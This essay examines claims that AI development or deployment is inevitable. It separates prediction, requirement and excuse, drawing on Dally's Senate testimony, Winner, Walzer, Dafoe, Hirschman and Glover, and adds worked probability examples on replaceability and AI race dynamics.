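# Inevitability claims in decisions to deploy risky AI

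## What an inevitability claim says

An inevitability claim is the statement that an AI development or deployment will happen whatever decision-makers choose. Such claims tend to come up in decisions about whether to build, buy, permit or use a system, and they matter because people who accept one may stop considering some of their options. For example, the chief scientist of the chip company NVIDIA appeared before a US Senate subcommittee on 12 September 2023. In *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA*, Dally (2023) wrote that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". His reasons were that AI algorithms are public, anyone can send AI software around the world in a moment, and many of the tools and models are open source. He added that no nation or company controls a "chokepoint", meaning something that every developer depends on and that its owner could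 withhold.

If Dally was right, nobody can recall an algorithm that people all over the world have already copied, and a country that forbids its own researchers to build AI systems cannot expect that nobody else will build them. But other options remain. In the same testimony, Dally backed licensing for AI services in high-risk sectors and wrote that developers should not release the most powerful models before they are safe and reliable. In Miller's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, he tells a senator that governments can effectively regulate how people use and deploy a model, but that its creation is harder to regulate because people will "create them somewhere else". Even on creation, he wrote only that rules would not be effective without every major power, which leaves open that they might be effective with all of them.

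### Five things people call inevitable

"AI is inevitable" can mean at least five things. The table shows each meaning using the example of a hospital whose board is considering a chatbot that gives patients medical advice.

| What people call inevitable | In the hospital's case | What stays open even if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Some company will build a chatbot that can give medical advice | Who gets access to it |
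| Spread | Many firms will sell such chatbots | Whether hospitals use them with patients |
| Use in a given setting | Hospitals in general will use them with patients | Whether this hospital does |
| Use by this organisation | This hospital will use one | When, for which patients and with what checks |
| Use now, with the safeguards at hand | This hospital will use one this month, with the checks it already has | Very little |

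Each row depends on the rows above it but does not follow from them. Suppose, for illustration, that invention is 95 per cent likely, that spread is 90 per cent likely given invention, and that the next three steps are 80, 60 and 50 per cent likely, each given the one before. The chance of the last row is then 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 0.21. Someone can therefore consistently be nearly certain that medical chatbots are coming and think there is only about a one in five chance that this hospital will have one running this month.

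The last two rows also differ from the others because the board is deciding whether the hospital adopts the chatbot, so a board member who predicts the answer is partly predicting her own vote. (The prediction makes more sense if an owner or a regulator would overrule the board.) Whether a claim is true can also depend on who is making the decision. A single hospital cannot stop medical chatbots from spreading, but a national regulator may be able to keep them away from patients. Dally himself noted that such a chatbot has to comply with the rules of the US Food and Drug Administration.

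His genie remark belongs in the first two rows. It applies to systems that existed in 2023, not to models that nobody had trained yet.

### Terms

Suppose two parents are wondering whether to give their ten-year-old a smartphone. "She'll end up with one whatever we do" is an inevitability claim. "She can't be safe on the walk to school without one" is an *indispensability claim*, the statement that people cannot reach a goal without a particular system. Different facts would refute the two claims. If a phone that only makes calls would keep her safe, the indispensability claim is false, but the inevitability claim could still be true.

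The *option set* is the set of courses of action that decision-makers actually compare, which may include delay, limited use, extra safeguards and refusal. The parents might compare a smartphone now, one next year, one that stays in the kitchen overnight, a basic phone, and no phone. An available option can be missing from the set because nobody brought it up.

*Scope shift* is the step from a broad claim to a narrow one without further argument. For example, a parent might say, "Children grow up with phones these days, so we should buy her this one on Saturday, with no limits on apps." The first claim may well be true, but it gives no reason to buy the phone on Saturday or to leave the apps unrestricted.

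*Restraint* is a decision to forgo, delay or limit a technology that somebody could build and that somebody wanted. A company that drops a product for lack of customers has therefore not shown restraint. School phone bans are an everyday example of restraint. Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, recalls that Americans came to see smartphones and social media as a fact of life, until data on harm to teenagers' mental health led school districts across the country to ban phones. He takes this as proof that what seemed fixed could be changed. The bans are good evidence that a technology's use can be limited in a given setting, but they are no evidence about its invention or spread, because the pupils still have phones at home.

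The disputes over AI concern a few kinds of system. One is the *frontier AI model*, a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the abilities of the best existing models and is trained with very large amounts of data and computing power. Dally used the term only for the next generation of models and warned that they may have unexpected capabilities that are hard to detect.

An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human decisions after a person activates it.

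A *military decision-support system* is software that gathers and analyses information for a commander and may also recommend targets or courses of action. The commander still makes the decision, at least formally.

### From determinism to "no alternative"

The idea behind inevitability claims is much older than AI. *Technological determinism* is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it. People who call AI inevitable rely mostly on the first of these claims. Scholars often trace determinism to the American economist Thorstein Veblen, who argued in the early twentieth century that machinery shapes how people think. Some trace it further back, to Karl Marx, though others deny that Marx was a determinist. In 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn gave the view an influential form, in which inventions come first and society catches up after a "cultural lag".

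Langdon Winner, an American political scientist, attacked this way of talking in MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998). He argued that anyone who looks closely at how a technology emerged finds choices by engineers, corporate planners and interested parties, rather than the laws and forces the prophets see. His example was the household refrigerator, which uses an electric motor instead of burning gas because the electric power industry swayed consumers decades ago. He also warned that such prophecies can be self-fulfilling, because people who believe they cannot change a trend see no point in trying, and so the trend continues. One magazine report he cited raised the fear that tracking devices might bring on Orwell's *1984*, and then concluded "Let the chips fall where they may."

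The refrigerator example shows that the design was open, but not that households might have ended up without mechanical refrigeration at all. It is too narrow to support Winner's statement that in technological change "nothing is historically necessary". His earlier work was more careful about timing. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) quotes a 1980 passage in which Winner says people have the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology, before investment and habit make it harder to change. The historian Thomas Hughes similarly argued that society and technology shape each other and that the balance between them changes over time, an idea he called technological momentum. On this view, an inevitability claim can be false when people first make it and become roughly true later, partly because they acted on it.

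Leach also retells Winner's case of the mechanical tomato harvester, which University of California researchers developed in the 1950s. The tomato industry lost an estimated 32,000 jobs as the machine spread. When an organisation representing farm workers sued university officials over the public money that funded it, many people saw the plaintiffs as enemies of progress, and their complaint about who paid and who gained was not properly considered.

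The best-known slogan of this kind comes from economic policy. In *Speech to Conservative Women's Conference*, about a year after she became British prime minister in 1979, Thatcher defended limits on pay and public spending by saying "I believe people accept there's no real alternative". Later in the speech she asked "What's the alternative?" and gave only one, to go on as before, which she said would bring more taxes, more borrowing and more unemployment. This was an indispensability claim, because she argued that no other policy would bring inflation under control. She considered only two options. She did not predict that spending would fall whatever anyone did, and she plainly feared that it would not.

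According to Wikipedia's *There is no alternative*, Norman St John-Stevas, a minister in Margaret Thatcher's cabinet who opposed her line, mocked the phrase by nicknaming her "Tina" after its initials. Popik's *TINA (There Is No Alternative)* cites an Irish newspaper of January 1981 reporting that some credited the nickname to the chancellor, Geoffrey Howe. Angela Merkel made the same argument in 2010, when she called her response to the European debt crisis *alternativlos*, "without alternative", and the term became Germany's inappropriate word of the year. David Cameron said in 2013, "If there was another way I would take it." Cameron's version is more useful to a listener because it implies that he had looked for other ways, and the listener can ask which ones.

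### Who makes these claims about AI

AI companies have the plainest interest in inevitability claims. Eisikovits points out that they make their living from adoption and gain when customers think it unavoidable. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, argues that companies keep money flowing into the computing infrastructure they need by describing artificial general intelligence (AGI) as always about to arrive. AGI is a loosely defined term for AI that would match or surpass people across a wide range of tasks. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) adds that uncertainty about the future can itself be a business opportunity, and gives the example of Worldcoin, a venture of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman that offers identity and financial infrastructure for the age of AI. NVIDIA's interest had more to do with Dally's second point than with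 his first. Governments put export controls on chokepoints, so a company that sells AI chips has reason to deny that chips are one.

Officials use the claim for different purposes. According to the AI Now Institute, it gives governments an excuse not to deal with the effects of present systems, and it has accompanied active support for American firms under both the Biden and the Trump administrations. Legislators at the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 repeated the claim too, and Leach suggests that it made their work easier, because problems that are part of an unstoppable process seem to need no policy. This explanation does not fit Senator Richard Blumenthal, who doubted that a pause in AI development would ever happen but was promoting a licensing law at the time. In Miller's transcript he presents regulation itself as inevitable, saying that "there will be regulation" and that the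 only question is how soon and what. He hoped for legislation by the end of 2023, but Congress did not pass his framework.

Some critics of AI also describe very powerful systems as nearly certain, to win support for safeguards against them. The AI Now Institute contends that these warnings have helped the industry by making flawed systems look all-powerful and by feeding the idea of an arms race with China. It cites increasingly aggressive export controls as one result, but it does not measure the effect, and the controls do little to help the companies that sell the chips. A speaker's motives are a reason to check a claim, but they don't show whether it is true.

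### Inevitability as an argument for caution

Someone can call a technology inevitable without concluding that everyone should hurry. Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, write about "empowered military AI", meaning systems that make lethal decisions independently. They tell planners to assume that AI will surpass human decision-making in war, and they call this inevitable and closer than people expect. They argue that people tire, forget and become emotional, and that fast operations would overwhelm anyone whose approval the machine had to wait for. They also argue that Russia and China have reasons to want such systems, since their working-age populations are shrinking, regimes of their type fear their own soldiers, and both fear an American lead. Hill and Gerras read history as showing that moral objections have seldom stopped a new weapon, while states have done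 better at writing rules for weapons that both sides already had.

They conclude from this that arms control has to accompany the technology as it develops. They expect it to fail to prevent such systems, but want it to head off a destabilising arms race and the wide spread of systems with no safety controls. They also want the United States to train a new generation of experts for the task and to work with potential adversaries as well as allies. In the table's terms, they accept that the systems will be invented but want to limit their spread and shape the terms of their use.

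In the same essay, Hill and Gerras call on the United States to lead in building these weapons, because "There is no seat at the arms control table without arms." Eisikovits grants that the military version of the inevitability argument is compelling, but worries that people who surrender to it will favour an arms race over arms control. Hill and Gerras show that one can accept the premise and keep arms control as a goal, though only by tying it to a building programme. They connect the two only through the sentence about the seat at the table, which they do not argue for.

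Hill and Gerras's evidence doesn't establish inevitability, because the motives of rival states are only reasons to expect an attempt, which can fail. They allow for this, but they would accept failure only after what they guess would be decades of honest research and hundreds of billions of dollars, so nobody could prove them wrong soon. Inevitability is quite defensible as an assumption for planning arms control, since preparing rules for a weapon that never works does little harm. It is a much riskier assumption on which to build the weapon, because by their own account fear of an American lead is one of the things that would drive Russia and China to build theirs.

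## Prediction, requirement and excuse in one argument

People who call an AI system inevitable usually go on to recommend that their own organisation use it, and some add that the organisation has no choice. They tend to leave out the steps between the prediction and the recommendation. The table fills in these steps for the hospital board that is considering a medical chatbot. Steps 1 to 5 are premises, step 6 is the conclusion, and step 7 is a further conclusion, about blame.

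| Step | In the hospital's case | What a critic can object |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Others will use systems of this kind whatever we do | Other hospitals will give their patients a medical chatbot | People are making this trend and could choose differently |
| 2. Our refusal would not prevent the harm | Patients would get bad advice from chatbots elsewhere | Refusal may reduce the harm without ending it |
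| 3. Refusal would cost us something we need | Patients would leave and take their fees with them | The loss may be small, or the hospital may manage without the money |
| 4. Only deploying this system now, as it is, would avoid that cost | A trial next spring, or more nurses on the telephone line, would not keep the patients | Nobody has compared the other courses |
| 5. That cost is worse than the harm our own use would add | Losing the fees is worse than the chatbot's mistakes | The patients who suffer from the mistakes don't keep the fees |
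| 6. Therefore we should deploy it now, as it is | The chatbot starts this month | This does not follow from step 1 alone |
| 7. And nobody should blame us | The board had no choice | The board compared its options and picked one |

The recommendation in step 6 does not need the prediction in step 1. If the hospital would lose something it needs by refusing, if only an immediate launch would prevent that loss, and if the loss is worse than the harm, then the board should launch whether or not other hospitals do. The prediction matters only as support for other premises. It can support step 3, because patients will not leave for a chatbot that no other hospital has. It can also support step 5, because a board that expects its patients to get bad advice from some chatbot anyway may count less harm against its own chatbot. The "someone else will do it" argument works this way. A speaker who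 goes straight from step 1 to step 6 makes a scope shift, and a listener can accept the prediction and still ask for the missing premises.

Step 7 fits badly with step 6. Justifying an act means arguing that it was right, while excusing it means granting that it was wrong, or at least regrettable, and arguing that the person could not reasonably have done otherwise. A board that weighed a trial against a full launch and chose the launch can try to justify its decision, but it can hardly also claim that it had no choice.

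### Three things "we have to" can mean

A hospital board member who says "we have to bring in this chatbot" may be predicting that the hospital will end up with one. She is right if it does. But a prediction doesn't give anyone a reason to act or relieve anyone of blame. A driver who correctly predicts that he will speed on the way home is still to blame for speeding.

She may instead mean that the hospital needs the chatbot to keep its patients. This is a means-end requirement, or indispensability claim, and one workable alternative is enough to refute it. But if the board has considered only one plan that would keep the patients, every part of that plan will seem necessary, even parts the hospital could drop or replace.

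The third use is as an excuse. After a patient has come to harm, "we had to" means that the board deserves less blame because its alternatives were too bad to take. Such excuses are sometimes good. Their strength depends on how bad the alternatives were and whether the board put itself in that position, for instance by cancelling the telephone line a year earlier.

Leonardi and Jackson (2004), in *Technological determinism and discursive closure in organizational mergers*, describe managers who point to inevitable technological change instead of taking responsibility for their decisions. "Discursive closure" means talk that shuts down discussion. The excuse works well in a merger because employees can't argue with technological change the way they can with a manager's judgement. Dotson (2015) writes that determinism's antidemocratic slant is well recognised, and that scholars have only recently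 returned to studying how people come to believe a technology is unavoidable.

### Necessary for what, and who can tell

The slide from one meaning of necessity to another is at least as old as Thucydides, the Athenian historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. *Just and Unjust Wars* (Walzer, 1977), a work of political philosophy, begins with an episode from 416 BC, when Athens demanded that Melos, a neutral island that Sparta had colonised, submit to its empire. In Thucydides' account, two Athenian generals tell the magistrates of Melos to leave justice aside and talk about what is feasible and necessary. They say that Athens must expand or lose what it has, because a neutral Melos makes it look weak and encourages its subjects to rebel, and that Melos must yield or be destroyed. The magistrates refused. After a siege of some months, the Athenians took the city, killed the men of military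 age and enslaved the women and children.

Walzer borrows another writer's remark that the word "necessity", in Greek as in English, covers both "indispensable" and "inevitable". At Melos the generals mixed the two meanings and relied on the second. Walzer then turns to the assembly in Athens, where citizens had voted for the policy. While they were still deciding, a speaker could not sensibly have argued that the destruction of Melos was inevitable, only that it was indispensable for keeping the empire.

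That claim invites two objections, which match steps 3 and 4 in the table. The first is that Athens may not have needed the empire, or may not have needed to dominate every member in the same way. Walzer reports that some Athenians doubted the need for the empire and that more doubted the need for uniform domination. The second objection is that the generals did not know that Athens would fall if it spared Melos. They were guessing at risks, and citizens could ask whether destroying the island would lower those risks and whether another policy would do so with less harm.

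Walzer concludes that when an outcome depends on a political decision, nobody can know it was inevitable until the deliberation is over, so only historians, not the people deciding, can judge whether it was. He admits that no record of the assembly's debate on Melos survives, and his account of it is partly his own reconstruction. His better evidence is Mytilene, an ally that had rebelled some years earlier. The assembly voted to kill all its men and enslave its women and children, felt something like repentance the next day, debated again and revoked the decree.

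Walzer is right about the people making the decision, but his rule is too strict for anyone else. A Melian spy could have counted likely votes and told the magistrates that an attack was probable. Even in hindsight, knowing that Athens destroyed Melos doesn't show that it had to. Hendrickson (2012), in *In Defense of Realism*, objects that Walzer misrepresents realists, the thinkers who explain war by interest and power. In Hendrickson's view, they recognise moral limits in war while putting the state's security and independence first. Walzer may well be unfair to the realists, but the distinction still holds, because someone who puts security first still has to show that a given measure is indispensable to it.

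Modern armies make the same kind of claim when they plead military necessity. Walzer calls the plea "a hyperbolical way of speaking, about probability and risk". On his account, a measure is necessary for reducing a risk only if no other course would improve the odds at all, and some other course nearly always would. Commanders could answer that they mean only that no other course brings the risk low enough. That can be true, but then they have to state what level of risk is low enough, and people can dispute that level.

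His example is Admiral Karl Dönitz's 1942 order forbidding German submarine crews to rescue survivors from the merchant ships they sank, or even to give them food and water. Dönitz argued that a submarine was in danger until it reached port, because aircraft and radar could find it anywhere. This was a reasonable description of many sinkings, but the order also covered cases where no such necessity existed. A few months earlier, for example, a German crew in the Arctic had pulled up beside the lifeboats of a ship it had just sunk and handed out bread and tinned meat. The convoy had scattered, its escorts had left, and German forces controlled the air and the sea, so helping added nothing to the crew's risk.

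### How competition narrows choices

Walzer's analysis bears mostly on whether an organisation needs a system. The prediction that others will go ahead regardless rests on some form of technological determinism. Sally Wyatt, a scholar of science and technology, distinguishes four kinds in *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008):

- *Justificatory* determinism is the kind that employers and politicians use to defend decisions such as job cuts.
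- *Descriptive* determinism is an account of technology driving social change that does not try to explain why it did so.
- *Methodological* determinism is a way of doing research, in which scholars start from the technologies a society had and then ask what people did with them.
- *Normative* determinism is the worry that technical systems have grown so large and complex that they have slipped out of political control.

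The categories help because the same sentence can belong to more than one of them. "Automation will change hospital work" is descriptive when a historian writes it and justificatory when a hospital director says it to staff she is about to dismiss. Critics of AI also use determinist language. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* cites an October 2025 video by the US senator Bernie Sanders that, in its interpretation, presents AI as fundamentally out of control. That portrayal is close to the normative category.

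Many scholars think determinism is wrong. Allan Dafoe, who studied it for his doctorate in the early 2010s, recalls being told at Cornell University that nobody serious believed it. He came to defend a limited version, which he explained in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. By then he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, which builds frontier models. His employer gains if people believe him, but he had formed the view before he worked there.

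Dafoe grants that technology has no will of its own and that people make every decision. He argues, roughly, that technology spreads through competition. Most groups are free to ignore a new technology at first. Then one group uses it to become richer or stronger in war, and its rivals either copy that group or gradually lose resources to it. Eventually, most of the remaining groups use the technology, even if none of them wanted everyone to use it.

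Farming may be an example. Dafoe notes evidence that the health and welfare of the median person probably fell between the agricultural and industrial revolutions. If so, people's wish for a better life poorly explains why farming lasted and spread. Competition explains it better, provided that farming villages could feed more people and so outnumber their neighbours.

The speed of the process depends heavily on the size of the advantage. Suppose ten firms of equal size share a market. One adopts a new system and grows by 5 per cent a year, while the other nine grow by 3 per cent. The adopter starts at a ninth of its rivals' combined size, so it has half the market after *t* years, when (1.05/1.03)ᵗ = 9. That takes about 114 years. If the adopter grows by 23 per cent a year instead, it takes about 12. This calculation leaves out imitation, which would spread the system faster. Both cases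 fit Dafoe's description, but a board has much longer to decide in the first.

Three further conditions must hold. First, the advantage has to remain after the system's own failures, because a firm ruined by its own system will not pull ahead. Harm to other people, by contrast, does not slow the adopter down unless those people can make the adopter pay for it. Second, rivals must be able to take something from those who refuse. A hospital with a fixed public budget and no competitor nearby has little to fear, and a national regulator has no rival that could take anything from it. Third, there must be no common rule binding all the competitors, because a law or treaty that everyone obeys removes the advantage of being first.

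Dafoe, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, cites some very regular trends as evidence that such forces exist. Germany and Japan were devastated in the Second World War but returned to their pre-war paths of economic growth within a decade. The number of transistors that fit on a chip has grown so steadily that people could predict it years ahead. Buildings have become taller, transport faster and materials more durable. Some technologies also have to come in a certain order. It is hard to imagine nuclear power before coal, for example.

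These patterns are good evidence against the idea that history is just the sum of what people intend. They are weaker evidence for competition in particular, because accumulating knowledge would also produce taller buildings and put coal before nuclear power. Chip-makers planned around the transistor trend, which may have helped it continue. Dafoe also says he looked at maximums, such as the most energy a civilisation could process. A record height for buildings shows what somebody can build, but not how many towns have towers. His trends therefore support predictions about invention better than predictions about use in a given setting.

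Dafoe still thinks individuals matter. He left academia to advise DeepMind's leaders because he regards AI as probably the most important development in history and thinks that much depends, at pivotal moments, on the ideas and character of the people in the room. This is consistent if competition largely determines whether a capability spreads, while people determine who builds it first, in what form and with what protections. If so, Dafoe and the scholars he criticises are partly answering different questions. Those scholars studied particular inventions closely and found that the bicycle's design was not fixed in advance. As with Winner's refrigerator, showing that an invention could have been designed differently does not show that people might have done without it.

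### Futility is a different claim

The second step of the argument, that refusing would not prevent the harm, resembles a standard objection to social reform. The economist Albert Hirschman collected such objections in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), and the post *Reactionary rhetoric* quotes his definitions of three. The *perversity thesis* is that a reform worsens the condition it is meant to improve. The *futility thesis* is that attempts to change society will "fail to 'make a dent'". The *jeopardy thesis* is that a reform is not worth making because it endangers something valuable that people already have.

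A futility claim is about what an action will achieve, whereas an inevitability claim is about what will happen. If medical chatbots will spread whatever anyone does, then any attempt to stop their spread is futile, but attempts to make them safer may still work. A measure can also be futile without the outcome being inevitable. For example, a ban by one hospital might have no effect on the spread of chatbots even though a national law would stop it. People can also use futility to argue that nothing will change. Hirschman's reactionaries did this to defend the existing order, while people who call AI inevitable usually want others to accept a new one.

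Dafoe's account helps to sort these claims by how strongly a system pushes back when people push it in some direction. If it pushes back with equal force, the effort is futile. If it pushes back with more force, the result is perverse. If it pushes back with less, part of the effect survives and the effort may have been worth making. A general appeal to competitive pressure does not show which of the three applies, so somebody has to estimate the size of the reaction to the specific measure.

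According to The New York Review of Books, Hirschman shows that the three objections are mechanical, hyperbolic and "often wrong". But a stock objection can still be right, so recognising one does not refute it. *The Rhetoric of Reaction* also devotes its last chapter to showing that reformers use similar arguments against conservatives. People who call a technology unstoppable therefore need to meet the same standard as people who say this of its regulation.

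### One claim taken line by line

Dafoe opens the 80,000 Hours interview with a short version of his view. It is a good test because it is more careful than most inevitability claims. He is answering an old saying against determinism, that technology merely opens a door and does not force people to do anything.

Dafoe accepts the part of the saying that technology "merely opens the door", and so accepts the critics' point that people are the ones who act. This part is a claim about what is possible, so it isn't any of Wyatt's kinds of determinism, and it doesn't imply anything about what people should do.

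The claim that military and economic competition "forces us through" the door uses "forces" in both of the senses that Walzer separates. It may be a forecast that people will go through, or it may mean that a group is required to go through to keep its position. The meaning of "us" also matters, because humanity as a whole has no competitor. The pressure acts only between groups, so an agreement among them could in principle relieve it.

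*Many groups can ignore the technology until one uses it to gain an advantage.* Because the claim depends on this condition, the first group to adopt a technology cannot excuse itself by saying that an existing user forced it to. It can say only that it expected another group to adopt first, and that forecast may be wrong. Companies at the frontier of AI are in this position more often than the companies that buy from them.

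*The pressure will "eventually" reach all the rest.* This is the inevitability claim itself, and it has no date. If a group still holds out after thirty years, a defender can say the pressure has not reached it yet. Walzer's objection about timing applies fully to a group deciding now, because the group cannot tell from "eventually" whether it would lose anything by waiting a year.

*Those groups then adopt it or lose resources to the adopters.* Dafoe's prediction therefore allows for some groups to refuse. The magistrates of Melos faced a choice of the same form and refused, and their city was destroyed. A hospital that refuses may lose only a few patients to hospitals that adopt, and the smaller the loss, the weaker the requirement to adopt and the excuse for adopting. The futility thesis does not follow either, since adopters may still differ in when they start and what safeguards they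 use.

Together, the lines give fair support to the view that a technology with a large military or economic advantage will spread among rivals who have no binding agreement. They do not show, and Dafoe does not claim, that any one organisation must deploy a particular system this month. He advises people who want to shape history to put their effort where it will have a lasting effect. The view that such a technology will spread would become justificatory, in Wyatt's sense, if a developer repeated it to defend a release.

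### Questions to ask

These questions separate a well-supported inevitability claim from a bare one. They apply equally to people who call AI's harms unavoidable.

1. **What exactly is inevitable?** "AI in medicine" is too broad to guide a decision. "Most hospitals in this country will let patients ask a chatbot about their symptoms" is narrow enough to check.

2. **By when?** A date tells the board whether it has time for a trial. Without one, nobody can tell a long delay from a failed prediction.

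3. **On what evidence?** A speaker should be able to point to a trend, a rival's actual purchases or a mechanism such as Dafoe's, and to show that its conditions hold in the case at hand. boyd (2024), in *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, suggests replacing "if x, then y" with probabilities, as a good doctor does when discussing a treatment. A technology makes some futures easier to reach and others harder. "Seventy per cent likely within five years" also lets a board weigh what it should do about the other thirty.

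4. **Which options did anyone examine?** For a requirement this is the question that matters most. The answer should cover the whole option set, refusal included, with an estimate of what each course would cost. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* Hirschman advises people to assess the dangers of both action and inaction, and to guard against both as far as possible.

5. **What would prove the claim wrong?** The speaker should name an observation in advance, such as fewer than a third of hospitals using a chatbot by 2030, and somebody should be responsible for looking. boyd complains that people who predict that AI will disrupt whole industries have built very little outside the sciences for finding out whether it does.

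## The claim that someone else will do it

A company about to release a risky AI system can admit the risk and still argue that holding back would change nothing, because a competitor would release something just as risky. This *replaceability argument* is much older than AI.

In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975; translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, Glover 2003), the British philosopher Jonathan Glover describes a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but he says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he doesn't. People defended British arms sales to South Africa in the same way. Glover points out that someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or a police torturer too, so the argument seems to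 excuse almost anything. Few people would accept it from a torturer. Even so, Glover thinks that anyone who judges acts by their consequences, as he does, will find the argument hard to rebut.

### What refusing can change

Glover distinguishes making no difference from making a very small one. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, and each bandit concludes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover answers with the *principle of divisibility*: where harm comes in degrees, each person who adds to it is responsible for a share of the total, even if nobody could notice that share alone. The principle does not cover outcomes with a sharp threshold, such as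 elections, where an extra vote for a candidate who is already winning changes nothing. Much of the harm from commercial pressure in AI comes in degrees. If ten companies each cut their safety testing slightly to keep up with the others, none of them can excuse itself by saying its cut was tiny.

The weapons scientist has a better case than the bandits, because if he refused, his replacement would do the whole job. Glover replies that the scientist overlooks the side effects of refusing. If he refuses, he can look for useful research, whereas a candidate who loses the post to him may not do anything useful. Refusing on principle also makes weapons work a little less respectable among his colleagues and lets him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. An AI company that declines to release a system can likewise assign its engineers to other work, and legislators may take it more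 seriously when it asks for rules.

Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these *spirals*. When fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls, and then even fewer buy it. One company's early release could start a spiral if it led a second company to hurry, and that led a third to hurry too. A refusal could also start a spiral in the other direction. Glover warns that people can seldom tell where a spiral will begin or how fast it will go, so a company can't count on others following its example.

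Side effects do not always decide whether an act is right. Glover imagines an obscure scientist with a large family, little money and hardly any chance of other work, and grants that taking the weapons job might be right for him. He contrasts ordinary people with someone like the philosopher Bertrand Russell, whose choices could matter a great deal because so many people paid attention to them. The companies that build the most capable AI models are few and closely watched, so their position is more like Russell's than an ordinary person's.

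The philosopher David Lyons showed why the common retort to the scientist, "What if everyone did that?", often fails. A full description of the act must include the fact that an equally qualified person would take the job if this scientist refused. If everyone in that position accepted, the result would be the same as if he alone did.

Fairness is another reason to refuse. Glover thinks a man who stops helping to push a car wrongs the others because they have to push harder, but a person who does not vote in an election that his party will win anyway wrongs nobody. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on the paper, replies that people who care about fairness object to shirking even when it burdens nobody else.

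Other people refuse because they do not want to be the one who does the harm. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that lies may even rule the world, but not through him. He objects that other people may suffer so that such a person can keep their hands clean. *George the Chemist* (Talanker 2021) discusses a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams that illustrates this objection. George opposes research on chemical and biological weapons. A senior colleague who also opposes it urges him to hide his views and take a job in it, so that somebody more eager doesn't get the post. A company that builds frontier AI because it expects to be more careful than its competitors reasons much like the colleague. Glover considers a scientist who takes the job intending to work as slowly as he can get away with, and warns that constant deceit in one part of a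 person's life is hard to keep from spreading to the rest. A careful company has a similar problem if it must match its competitors' pace to have any influence.

Psychologists have also studied how replaceability affects blame. *If not me, then who?* presents a model that simulates what would have happened if someone else had been in a person's place. The model predicts that the harder someone would have been to replace, the more responsible people hold them. This is a claim about how people judge, and their judgments could be wrong. But a company that tells investors it is far ahead of everyone cannot easily tell critics that a rival would immediately take its place.

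### A worked example

Suppose an electricity grid operator will install only one AI controller. Company A's system has a 4 per cent chance of a harmful failure, and company B's has a 5 per cent chance. The figures are invented.

| What A does | What B does | Calculation | Chance of harmful failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploys now | Stays out | | 4% |
| Abstains | Deploys with probability 0.7 | 0.7 × 5% | 3.5% |
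| Abstains | Certainly deploys | | 5% |
| Delays, cutting its own risk to 2% | Gets in first with probability 0.5 | 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 2% | 3.5% |
| Deploys now | Also deploys, if the grid allows both | 1 − 0.96 × 0.95 | 8.8% |

If B would deploy with probability 0.7, A makes the grid safer by abstaining, even though B's system is worse. Deploying A's system makes the grid safer only if that probability is above 0.8, so "someone else will probably do it" is too weak a claim to justify A's deployment.

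If B is certain to deploy once A abstains, deploying now is better than abstaining. But A can also delay. If delay halves A's risk and gives B only an even chance of deploying first, the total risk is 3.5 per cent, which is lower than if A deploys now. Delay remains less risky until B's chance of deploying first reaches two thirds. People who argue that a rival is certain to act often overlook this option because they compare only immediate deployment with permanent refusal.

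The last row drops the assumption that only one system can be deployed. If both companies deploy and their failures are independent, the risk is 8.8 per cent, against 5 per cent if only B deploys. A then can't justify deploying on the grounds that B is certain to, because A's system adds 3.8 points to the risk instead of replacing B's. The combined risk could be as low as 5 per cent if the two systems tended to fail together, and would be 9 per cent if they never did. Many AI products fit this case, since customers can use several chatbots at once.

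The example ignores the benefits of both systems and assumes that their failures are equally bad. It also assumes that A knows B's failure rate. In practice, each company may well believe its own system is safer, and then both can use the same calculation to justify deploying.

### The security dilemma

B may also be hurrying only because it expects A to deploy. The political scientist Robert Jervis described this problem among states in 1978 and called it the *security dilemma*. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) summarises it as one state's defensive measures making others less secure and so setting off a competitive spiral. This can happen even if none of the states wants a conflict.

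Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that advanced AI could make the dilemma severe. States can count each other's planes and missiles, but they have only imprecise tests for AI capability, so two states might each think they would win a war. One might also fear that the other would soon be able to find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, and so destroy its nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could prevent this. Rendall and his co-authors reply that even a mistaken fear could make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

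Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026). Each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. A laboratory that slows down alone may lose its edge, and one that reports its failures makes everyone safer but puts itself at a disadvantage. Governments face the same dilemma, because Washington fears that China will catch up and Beijing fears falling further behind.

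Whether a race between laboratories is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous it is to rush. Suppose that each of two laboratories values winning at 10, losing to the other at 4 and a disaster at 0. If both are careful, there is no disaster and each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 7. If only one rushes, it is sure to win unless there is a disaster, which has probability *d*, so rushing is worth 10 × (1 − *d*). This is more than 7 only when *d* is below 30 per cent. Below that level, each laboratory does better by rushing whatever the other does, and only an enforceable agreement would restrain them. Above it, each prefers to be careful if it trusts the other to be careful, so good evidence about the other's conduct might be enough. Two people who agree about the rivalry can therefore disagree about the remedy because they disagree about how dangerous the systems are.

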